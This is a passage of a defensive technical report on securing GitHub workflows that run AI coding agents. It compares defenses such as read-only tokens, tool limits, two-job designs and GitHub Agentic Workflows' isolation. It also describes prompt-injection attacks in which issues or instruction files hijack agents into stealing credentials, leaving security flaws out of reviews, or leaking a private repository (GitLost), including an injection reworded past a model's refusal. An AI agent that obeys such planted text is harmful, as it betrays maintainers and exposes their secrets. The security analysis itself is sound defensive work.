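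The table shows how many of the chosen attacks each defense covers, so it doesn't give the odds of a real attack succeeding. Removing shell commands blocked the thefts the researchers tried, but they caution that it may leave other ways to reach a credential. An attacker who studies the restrictions may find one, as Fendley's team did with Google's action.

### Who may start the agent

Outsiders can't use an issue or pull request to reach the model, tools or credentials if it never starts a run. Claude Code Action and the Codex Action check for write access by default, and maintainers can add a condition on the sender's role to any workflow. However, outsiders then get no automatic labels, replies or reviews, which are often the reason for installing the agent.

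A stranger's text can still reach the agent when a maintainer starts the run. Claude Code Action has a setting that limits whose comments Claude receives. This reduces the exposure but may also keep out useful details from the users who reported the problem.

Anthropic warns that its GitHub Action doesn't check the permissions of bots that maintainers have allowed, so allowing all bots on a public project can let anyone who creates a GitHub App trigger the agent. It recommends naming each trusted app instead.

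A project with many workflows also depends on every file having the right condition. In June, GitHub (2026) introduced central policies on who and what may start workflows. GitHub applies them before a run begins, so a mistake in one workflow file can't override them. Administrators can use a trial mode to see what a rule would block before they enforce it. The rules can also let people contribute code without letting them run pipelines, since write access otherwise allows both.

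### Human approval

If a maintainer must approve each run, outsiders can still use the service but have to wait. Isbarov and colleagues did not score this measure in their table because it changes the service instead of hardening the agent.

The weaker option in GitHub's approval setting for pull requests from forks covers only first-time contributors, so someone can submit a harmless correction and later send a malicious change that runs without approval. Y-Security's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet*, which republishes guidance from OWASP, therefore recommends the stronger option, which requires approval for all external contributors. The setting doesn't cover new issues, but maintainers can have the agent start on an issue only when one of them applies a particular label.

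Since July 28, 2026, GitHub has also held workflow runs it considers suspicious in public repositories. According to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026), someone with write access has to approve a held run in a logged-in browser session. GitHub hasn't disclosed how it picks these runs. It introduced the hold after attackers used stolen credentials to push malicious workflow files, so the hold may do little to stop someone from misusing a legitimate workflow through a GitHub issue.

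How well approval works depends on how carefully the maintainer inspects the run. TechRepublic suggests checking who started the run, what changed in the workflow files, which permissions the run requests and whether it downloads unfamiliar code. If the run uses an agent, the maintainer also needs to look for changed instruction files and hidden text.

A person can also approve the agent's work after it is done. When someone asks Claude Code Action for a change, it normally commits the code to a new branch and posts a link, and a person has to open the pull request. This takes one click and gives the maintainers a chance to read the code before anyone proposes merging it.

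### Tokens for each job

Maintainers can give the agent's job a read-only token and leave any changes to a second job, as in OpenAI's labeler. This makes the workflow more complicated, and passing results between the jobs takes some care.

Older projects may lack even a read-only workflow token, the basic restriction. Houwing notes that GitHub made read-only the default in February 2023, but only for new organizations and repositories. Maintainers of existing ones had to switch to it themselves.

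A read-only token doesn't protect the agent's API key, and read access can itself be dangerous. Levi's *GitLost* describes an attack in which an issue in a public repository led an agent to leak data from the same organization's private repositories.

GitHub's Agentic Workflows product, now generally available, packages the two-job design. It gives agents read-only access by default and makes changes through separate jobs. These protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026).

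The type of token matters as much as its permissions. Anthropic lets strangers start its action only if the maintainers supply a token themselves, which keeps the Claude app's more powerful token out of those runs. It recommends the workflow token and warns against a personal access token. A personal token stays the same from run to run, so attackers might recover it piece by piece.

Telling checkout not to store the workflow token is the only defense in GitInject's table that had no drawback. It takes one line, and Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses the checkout action, with or without an agent. However, workflows that push changes later in the job need another way to log in, and the agent may still have the token if the maintainers pass it to one of the agent's tools.

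### A short list of tools

Removing the tested shell commands stopped all four credential thefts in GitInject, including the theft of the Gemini API key, which the checkout setting had not prevented. The manipulated reviews and the billing attack still worked because they don't depend on shell commands.

A short list of allowed tools is safe only if each tool on it is safe. At Google, an agent could publish credentials just by editing an issue, and in Claude Code Action the file-reading tool could reach an API key that the shell could not. Maintainers therefore need to check what a stranger could do with each allowed tool. Isbarov and colleagues warn that an agent without a shell might still write a malicious file that a later step runs. OpenAI advises running Codex as the last step in its job so that its changes can't affect later steps there.

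If an agent needs a tool that changes something, limiting the number of calls can help. Anthropic lets maintainers cap how many times Claude may run a particular script, for example at two label changes per run. A hijacked agent could still add two wrong labels, but it couldn't relabel the whole project.

Maintainers should also test that the list takes effect by confirming that a harmless command not on it fails in a test run. Gemini CLI twice failed to enforce Google's own lists of permitted commands, and reading the workflow files would not have revealed the problem.

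### Strangers' instruction files

Removing Markdown files from the checkout stopped all six GitInject attacks that used an instruction file. It had no effect on instructions in the pull request's description. It also prevents the agent from reviewing changes to the documentation and from using the owner's guidance if that is in a Markdown file.

A filter that removes only Markdown files would miss other types of file that an agent can load. Isbarov and colleagues point out that Gemini CLI can read custom commands from TOML files, a common configuration format, and that Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. They didn't test these as ways to attack.

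Controlling where the files go avoids some of these problems. Anthropic recommends checking out the project's own branch in the main folder, where the agent starts, and the pull request in a subfolder if the agent needs its files. The agent can still read a contributor's documentation. GitInject's defense trials didn't include this layout, so there is no comparable figure for how well it works.

Anthropic also indicates that Claude Code Action restores project configuration from the base branch, while the lower-level Claude Code Base Action does not, but it doesn't list which files are restored. GitInject's attacks through CLAUDE.md worked on Claude Code Action, possibly on an earlier version, so maintainers should test the protection before relying on it.

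### An issue number instead of its text

Wang and colleagues recommend passing the agent an issue's number instead of its text. This keeps a stranger's words out of the maintainers' prompt, but the agent still reads them when it fetches the issue.

Passing the number also requires giving the agent a tool. A model that receives the text directly needs no tools, which is usually safer for simple jobs such as labeling. Passing the number makes more sense for an agent that needs tools anyway.

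### Outputs from a fixed list

If a script accepts only certain answers, a hijacked model can only choose the wrong one. A labeling job, for example, can reject anything that isn't one of the project's labels. The same check stops the model from putting a stolen key in its answer.

The check has to cover the values as well as the format, and OpenAI's labeler did not check the values. It also has to confirm which issue the answer applies to, which Google's example did not do.

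Restricting an agent's output to a list of permitted values prevents it from writing freely. That is acceptable for labels, but code reviews and replies to users have to be prose, and checking output against such a list cannot establish that a review mentioned every flaw.

### Why a warning in the prompt is not a boundary

A good limit would hold even if the model did everything an attacker asked. A token without write access is such a limit, unlike a prompt that tells the model to ignore instructions in issues.

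Wang and colleagues found many vulnerable workflows that relied directly on such warnings. They call the warnings soft constraints because the same model has to apply them and read the attacker's text. An attacker can also read the warning in a public project's workflow file and word an injection to get past it.

Warnings are still worth including. Microsoft advises maintainers to name the places where untrusted text appears, state that none of it is an instruction, and describe the one task the agent should do. It describes this as an extra layer that blocks simple attacks and makes the agent more predictable. Warnings have almost no drawbacks of their own, so the main danger is that maintainers will rely on them and leave out a stronger limit.

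### Tightening an issue-sorting workflow

GitInject's defense trials covered only pull requests, but the same reasoning applies to issues. Suppose a project runs an agent on every new issue, whoever opens it. The workflow pastes the issue into the prompt and stores a read/write token at checkout. The agent has a shell, editing tools, web access and an API key for its model. If the model follows malicious instructions in an issue, the attacker can change the project's code, steal the token and the API key, and run commands on the runner.

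The maintainers could tighten it one change at a time:

1. **Limit the token to reading code and writing to issues.** The attacker can't use it to change the code. They can still steal the API key, run commands and edit any issue.
2. **Skip the checkout step, since sorting issues rarely requires the code.** This removes the copy of the token on disk. The API key is still exposed, and so is the token wherever the agent's tools use it.
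3. **Remove the shell, editing and web tools.** The agent can now only read and label issues. A hostile issue could still make it mislabel other people's issues.
4. **Move the labeling to a second job.** The agent's own token is now read-only. But the second job can write to issues, and it acts on whatever the agent returns.
5. **Accept only labels from a fixed list, and take the issue number from GitHub.** The attacker can now get only a wrong label, and only on their own issue. The API key is still in the agent's process, where a flaw in a remaining tool might expose it.
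6. **Replace the agent with a single request to a model that has no tools.** The workflow sends the issue's text with the request. The model has no way to reach the key or the runner, but a stranger can still run up the bill.
7. **Cap the length of the text, and use a separate API key with a spending limit.** The remaining risks are a wrong label and a flood of issues that uses up the budget and stops the labeling.

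The project keeps automatic labels for everyone but loses the written first reply, which was why Cline had installed its agent. A maintainer who wants written replies could let an agent draft them after someone on the project has read and labeled the issue.

The final version of the labeler also satisfies Microsoft's "Agents Rule of Two", which says a workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, tools that give access to secrets or sensitive systems, and tools that can change things or communicate externally. The labeler processes strangers' text and its output changes a label, but the model has no access to secrets. OpenAI made a similar choice when it replaced the agent in its own issue labeler.

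### Protecting release credentials

The attack on Cline resembled one on the computer-vision library Ultralytics 14 months earlier. Houwing describes four malicious releases of the library, each containing a cryptocurrency miner. The project's release workflow built two of them from a poisoned cache, and the attackers uploaded the other two with a PyPI token that nobody had revoked. At Cline, too, the attacker probably got in through a cache and then published with a token that should have stopped working.

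A nightly build should have its own credential that can't publish production releases. This requires a separate package on npm and a separate publisher on the extension stores. The drawback is that users of nightly versions have to switch to the new name.

**Short-lived publishing tokens.** Trusted publishing helps only if maintainers also block long-lived tokens, as the attack on Cline showed. It doesn't stop an attacker who controls the publishing job while it runs, so important releases also benefit from a required approval at the registry.

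**No shared caches.** OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* recommends turning off all caching in release workflows. The cost is a slower build.

GitHub's new cache limit reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because runs started by a code push, on a schedule or manually can still write to the cache. An agent that sorts strangers' issues on a schedule therefore keeps its write access, even though the text it reads is just as untrusted.

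After an incident, maintainers should check that each old credential has been revoked by trying to log in to the registry with it. This check would have revealed Cline's mistake, and it takes minutes if the project has a record of which jobs held which credentials.

### What the vendors advise

GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all tell maintainers to limit the agent's access, but their products enforce different parts of that advice.

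| | GitHub | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start the agent by default | Depends on the workflow's trigger | People with write access | People with write access | No check in the action that Wang and colleagues studied |
| Main protection for credentials | Read-only token and no secrets for ordinary runs from forks | Filters secrets from commands when strangers can start Claude | Removes administrator rights before Codex starts | Filters the API key from commands |
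| Strangers' files | Checkout blocks forks' code in certain privileged runs | Keep the pull request out of the main folder | Limit file access with the sandbox | Ignore a folder's configuration until maintainers trust it |
| Defaults changed in 2026 | Checkout, cache writes, suspicious runs and `pull_request_target` | Human account required in agent mode, and public summaries turned off | None described in its guide | Folder trust, and enforcement of permitted commands |

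GitHub's changes mostly protect pull requests, so an agent that responds to issues benefits mainly from the cache limit. GitHub postponed the checkout change for older versions, originally planned for July 16, and by July 30 TechRepublic reported that it was in place for everything except version 1 and workflows pinned to a specific release or commit. Houwing notes that many of the other new protections are optional for existing organizations, so an older project can miss them.

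Anthropic gives the most detailed advice on letting strangers trigger an agent. It recommends minimal permissions, few tools and validation of every output, and says that its filter for secrets reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Yet the Claude app requests some permissions, including write access to workflow files, that Anthropic says it doesn't yet use and will need only for future features. Requesting this access early conflicts with Anthropic's own advice, and a token that can edit workflow files could let an attacker change the pipeline itself.

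OpenAI recommends running Codex only on trusted events or after explicit approval. Maintainers could easily miss its warning that the read-only setting alone doesn't protect secrets. Codex can't change files or use the network in that mode, but it still runs with elevated privileges unless another setting removes them. OpenAI's advice to sanitize text from issues and pull requests is less useful, because maintainers can strip hidden characters but can't remove every sentence that a model might take as an instruction.

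OpenAI's example workflow also gives Codex more access than the task requires. The job that runs Codex can write to pull requests, even though a second job posts the review. The example leaves checkout's token storage on, too. A maintainer who copies it can make the Codex job read-only and turn off token storage without affecting the review.

GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) calls Google's new treatment of folders a breaking change. Editing a pipeline is extra work for maintainers, but it prompts them to look at the setting. Under the old default, a stranger's configuration could load without any sign to them that it had.

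## What does isolating the agent and its runner add?

Isolation can stop a hijacked agent from reaching credentials and most of the internet, and from writing to the repository, but it can't protect data that the maintainers have allowed the agent to read and publish. Researchers demonstrated this limit in July 2026 with the GitLost attack.

### Four kinds of isolation

A fresh runner for every job keeps one job from tampering with the next. GitHub discards its virtual machines after use, so anything an attacker installed on one disappears. InfoQ (2026) says short-lived environments prevent persistence for this reason. But a fresh machine doesn't protect the credentials on it during the job. An attacker can also leave altered files in storage that outlives the machine, as probably happened with Cline's cache.

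A project that runs jobs on its own long-lived machine loses that protection unless it wipes the machine between jobs. An attacker who gets an agent to run a command there can leave a program running in the background, wait for a more privileged job to start, and take that job's credentials. Giving the agent's job a weak token doesn't prevent this. The machine may also be inside a company's network, where it can reach internal services that GitHub's machines can't. It is safest to start a new virtual machine for each job and to keep any workflow that strangers can trigger off the machines that build releases.

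Within a single job, a sandbox restricts which files the agent's commands can open and which other programs they can inspect, so a hijacked agent can't simply collect every credential on the runner. It protects only against what runs inside it. Claude Code's file-reading tool, for example, ran outside the sandbox for shell commands. In Depi's tests, Codex's sandbox failed to contain the agent's commands.

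Limits on outgoing network traffic stop the agent from sending data to an attacker's server or downloading a program from one. They don't stop leaks through GitHub itself, which is how the stolen credentials got out in Comment and Control.

The fourth kind of isolation is the two-job design, in which the agent reads untrusted text in one job and a separate job writes to the repository. This prevents a hijacked agent from changing the repository directly, but the protection depends on how well the agent's output is checked before the second job uses it.

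### How GitHub Agentic Workflows runs an agent

GitHub Agentic Workflows combines all four kinds. Maintainers describe a task in plain language in a Markdown file whose header sets permissions, and a compiler turns the file into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow. GitHub opened the product to public preview on June 11 (GitHub, 2026). *Under the hood* (GitHub, 2026) assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and misuse the channels it is given.

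GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a run in roughly this order:

1. **Compile the workflow.** The compiler pins each action to an exact commit. In strict mode, which is the default, it rejects write permissions for the agent and network rules that use wildcards.
2. **Check the sender and clean the text.** A first job checks the role of whoever triggered the run. The next job neutralizes HTML tags, removes links to untrusted sites and cuts off very long text. Ordinary sentences pass through, including any that contain instructions.
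3. **Start the agent with read-only access.** The agent runs in a container, a walled-off environment on the runner. It reads GitHub through a separate tool server.
4. **Route its traffic through a firewall.** The agent can connect only to sites on a list that the maintainers control.
5. **Store its proposals.** If the agent wants to post a comment or open a pull request, the system saves the request in a file and doesn't carry it out yet.
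6. **Check the proposals.** Fixed rules limit the type and number of actions, for example to three pull requests per run, and remove secrets and unwanted links. A separate job also asks a model to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. It has no write access.
7. **Apply what passes.** Separate jobs carry out the approved actions, each with only the permissions it needs. The job that posts a comment can write to issues but can't change code.

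The agent's container holds neither the model key nor the GitHub token. A proxy in another container adds the model key to each request, and a gateway holds the credentials for the tool servers. This removes the weakness that allowed the thefts from Claude Code and Gemini CLI, where the key was in the agent's own process.

GitHub warns, however, that the proxy doesn't authenticate callers, so maintainers shouldn't rely on it to stop code already running in the agent's container. Such code couldn't read the model key, but it could presumably send requests through the proxy and spend the project's money.

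GitHub also filters what the agent reads through its GitHub tools, based on who wrote it. The strictest of the four levels admits only merged content. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* recommends this level for agents that review or refactor code. In public repositories, the default level admits content from owners, members and collaborators. A project that wants its agent to look up strangers' issues must lower the level, the same trade-off that Cline and OpenAI faced.

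### Costs and failures

A strict container breaks many coding agents because they expect to use the compilers and other programs on the runner. As a compromise, GitHub gives the agent read-only access to most of the runner's file system and hides selected paths. This avoids reinstalling every tool inside the container, but GitHub has to hide every path that might hold something sensitive.

The firewall can also block legitimate work. It blocked the server that supplies packages for the Go programming language during an automated test run for GitHub's *feat: implement private-to-public-flows* (2026), a July pull request to the product's own code. The build failed, probably because of the block. Maintainers can add a site to the list, but every addition gives a hijacked agent another place to send data.

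The same pull request records a failure of the threat check. The model produced no verdict for one workflow, which still opened a new pull request, with a warning that a person had to review it. *Security Architecture* states that the check must return a safe verdict before anything is written. However, GitHub also lets maintainers choose whether a finding blocks the output or sends it for review, and this workflow was set only to warn. A project that relies on the check should set it to block.

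Even when it works, the threat check is a weaker barrier than the fixed rules because it uses the same AI engine as the agent by default and reads text that an attacker may have influenced. Maintainers can add conventional scanners, which don't depend on a model's judgment, to check for credentials and insecure code.

GitHub doesn't document how much time or money the design adds to a run, but the threat check requires at least one more model call. GitInject didn't test Agentic Workflows, so there is no count of blocked attacks to compare with the earlier table of defenses.

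### Limits on the Copilot agent

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has some of the same protections. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, Copilot can change only the repository it is working in. Workflows don't run on its changes until someone with write access approves them. The person who asked for the work can't approve the resulting pull request, so a project that requires approvals still gets a second person's review.

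Copilot's firewall applies only to programs that the agent starts through its shell tool. It doesn't cover the servers that supply extra tools or the setup steps that maintainers configure. GitHub also says that sophisticated attacks may get around the firewall and that maintainers shouldn't treat it as a complete security solution.

The default list of permitted sites is also long. It includes the main package registries for more than ten programming languages and public container registries. Copilot needs them to install a project's dependencies, but anyone can publish to many of them, so the firewall can't keep malicious packages off the runner.

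When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request that shows the address and the command that tried to reach it. An unfamiliar address can alert a maintainer that something may have hijacked the agent. Organization owners can also stop repositories from adding their own sites to the list of allowed sites.

### GitLost

Noma Security published GitLost on July 6, 2026. Levi, who leads its research, describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The workflow then read the issue's title and body and replied with a comment. Its agent could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

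The researchers wrote an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive and included a question about a file in a private repository. The agent fetched the file and posted its contents in a public comment. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the model had refused the same instruction when it appeared alone, but complied after a change of wording.

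Noma used its own repositories, and the file was a short README with nothing sensitive in it. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the agent also posted a README from a public repository and found no README in a third repository. The same method would work for any private file that the agent could read and fit into a comment.

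The agent stayed within its permissions throughout, so the isolation had nothing to block:

| Protection | What it restricts | Why it didn't prevent the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh runner | What survives after a job | The attack didn't need to leave anything on the runner |
| Container | Files and credentials on the runner | The file came from GitHub through a permitted tool |
| Firewall | Connections to outside sites | GitHub supplied the file and published the comment |
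| Read-only access | Changes to repositories | The attacker only needed the agent to read |
| Separate write job | The type and number of actions | The workflow allowed a comment, and no rule checked whether its text was private |
| Threat check | Leaked secrets and malicious code | A README need not contain either |

It isn't clear whether the threat check ran on the comment, but if it did, it let the comment through. MCP Directory's *GitLost* (2026), which examines the test's public files, says the check was active and the new wording got past it. Levi's own account describes only the agent's model failing to refuse.

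An outsider would also have needed help to start the run, since strangers can't normally assign issues in someone else's repository. Levi says an automation assigned the issue, while MCP Directory reports the researchers assigned it themselves. Levi adds that the attack worked with other triggers. A workflow that starts whenever someone opens an issue would let an outsider start the run without help.

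The test also does not show whether GitHub's author filter would stop a real stranger. Noma controlled the repositories, so its account may have counted as trusted. The filter applies to content that the agent fetches with its tools, but a workflow can also place an issue's text directly in the prompt.

### Was it GitHub's flaw?

Several developers argued that the researchers had created the dangerous condition themselves. The workflow file's permissions covered only its own repository, so the researchers had supplied a separate token with wider access to let the agent read a private repository. One developer pointed out that GitHub already advised maintainers in its documentation to give the agent access to as few repositories as possible.

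According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, the agent can by default read only its own repository and public ones. An owner has to supply a personal access token or a GitHub App before the agent can read other private repositories, so a project that hasn't done this isn't exposed to GitLost.

Once an owner supplies such a token, however, the defaults are less cautious. The agent can read everything the token gives access to unless the owner uses a setting that restricts it to particular repositories. Either a narrower token or one line in the workflow's header would have prevented the agent from reading the private file.

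MCP Directory replies to the developers that a demonstration has to create the condition it demonstrates, and that a single organization-wide token is convenient enough for real companies to use. That seems plausible, but nobody has published a count of workflows that combine such a token with public issues and public replies. GitLost is therefore better evidence about the design than about how many organizations are at risk. A maintainer could use every layer of GitHub's isolation and still leak private code through one token with overly broad access.

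### GitHub's response

Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing. It proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. In early July, The Next Web reported that GitHub hadn't added the note and hadn't answered questions from The Register. The security vendor kiteworks, in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, writes that GitHub updated its documentation afterward and that Noma still considers the design flaw unfixed. Kiteworks doesn't say what GitHub changed.

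*GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) found no reports of real attacks using GitLost and no CVE for it as of September 7.

GitHub's code suggests a more direct remedy, which is to protect by default against moving private data to public places. One protection limits the agent to public repositories, and another depends on whether the agent is writing somewhere public. The July pull request whose tests ran into the firewall lets maintainers opt out of these protections. In strict mode, they can exempt particular tool servers from the second protection but can't turn everything off at once.

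GitHub merged that pull request on July 12, six days after Noma's disclosure, but the change may not have been a response to it. GitHub had announced in March that it was working on controls based on whether a repository is public or private, and the specification for the protections already existed when the pull request opened. If the protections work as described, they should block a workflow like Noma's unless its owner opts out.

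### Permitted data and manipulated judgment

A rule against moving private data to public places works because software can enforce it by tracking where the data came from and where it is going, without understanding the text. Some workflows need an exception. If an agent answers public questions from a company's private documentation, the workflow's owner has to let it include private text in public comments, and neither a container nor a firewall can determine which sentences are safe to quote.

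For such cases, the owner has to decide in advance what the agent may read. In SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, Levi recommends narrowly scoped credentials and review of the agent's output before publication. He doesn't expect a filter to recognize every injected instruction. The company in this example could copy the documents it is willing to publish into a separate repository and give the agent access only to that repository. It would have to keep the copy up to date, but a stranger could no longer use the agent to read anything else.

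Isolation also can't correct a judgment that an attacker has manipulated. In GitInject's approval test, an instruction file in a pull request led the agent to leave a security flaw out of its review. If the same thing happened in GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent would stay inside its container, contact only permitted sites and propose a single review comment. The comment would contain no secret and no malicious code, so the fixed rules would not reject it.

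The threat check might catch the omission, but it is poorly suited to the task. It receives the agent's proposed output and the context of the task, without access to the live repository, and it looks mainly for harmful content rather than omissions. To find the missing warning, it would have to review the code again. GitHub's filter on authors could keep some misleading text from the agent, but a reviewer still has to read the stranger's change. The agent's container does not protect a maintainer who merges code because the agent found no problems.
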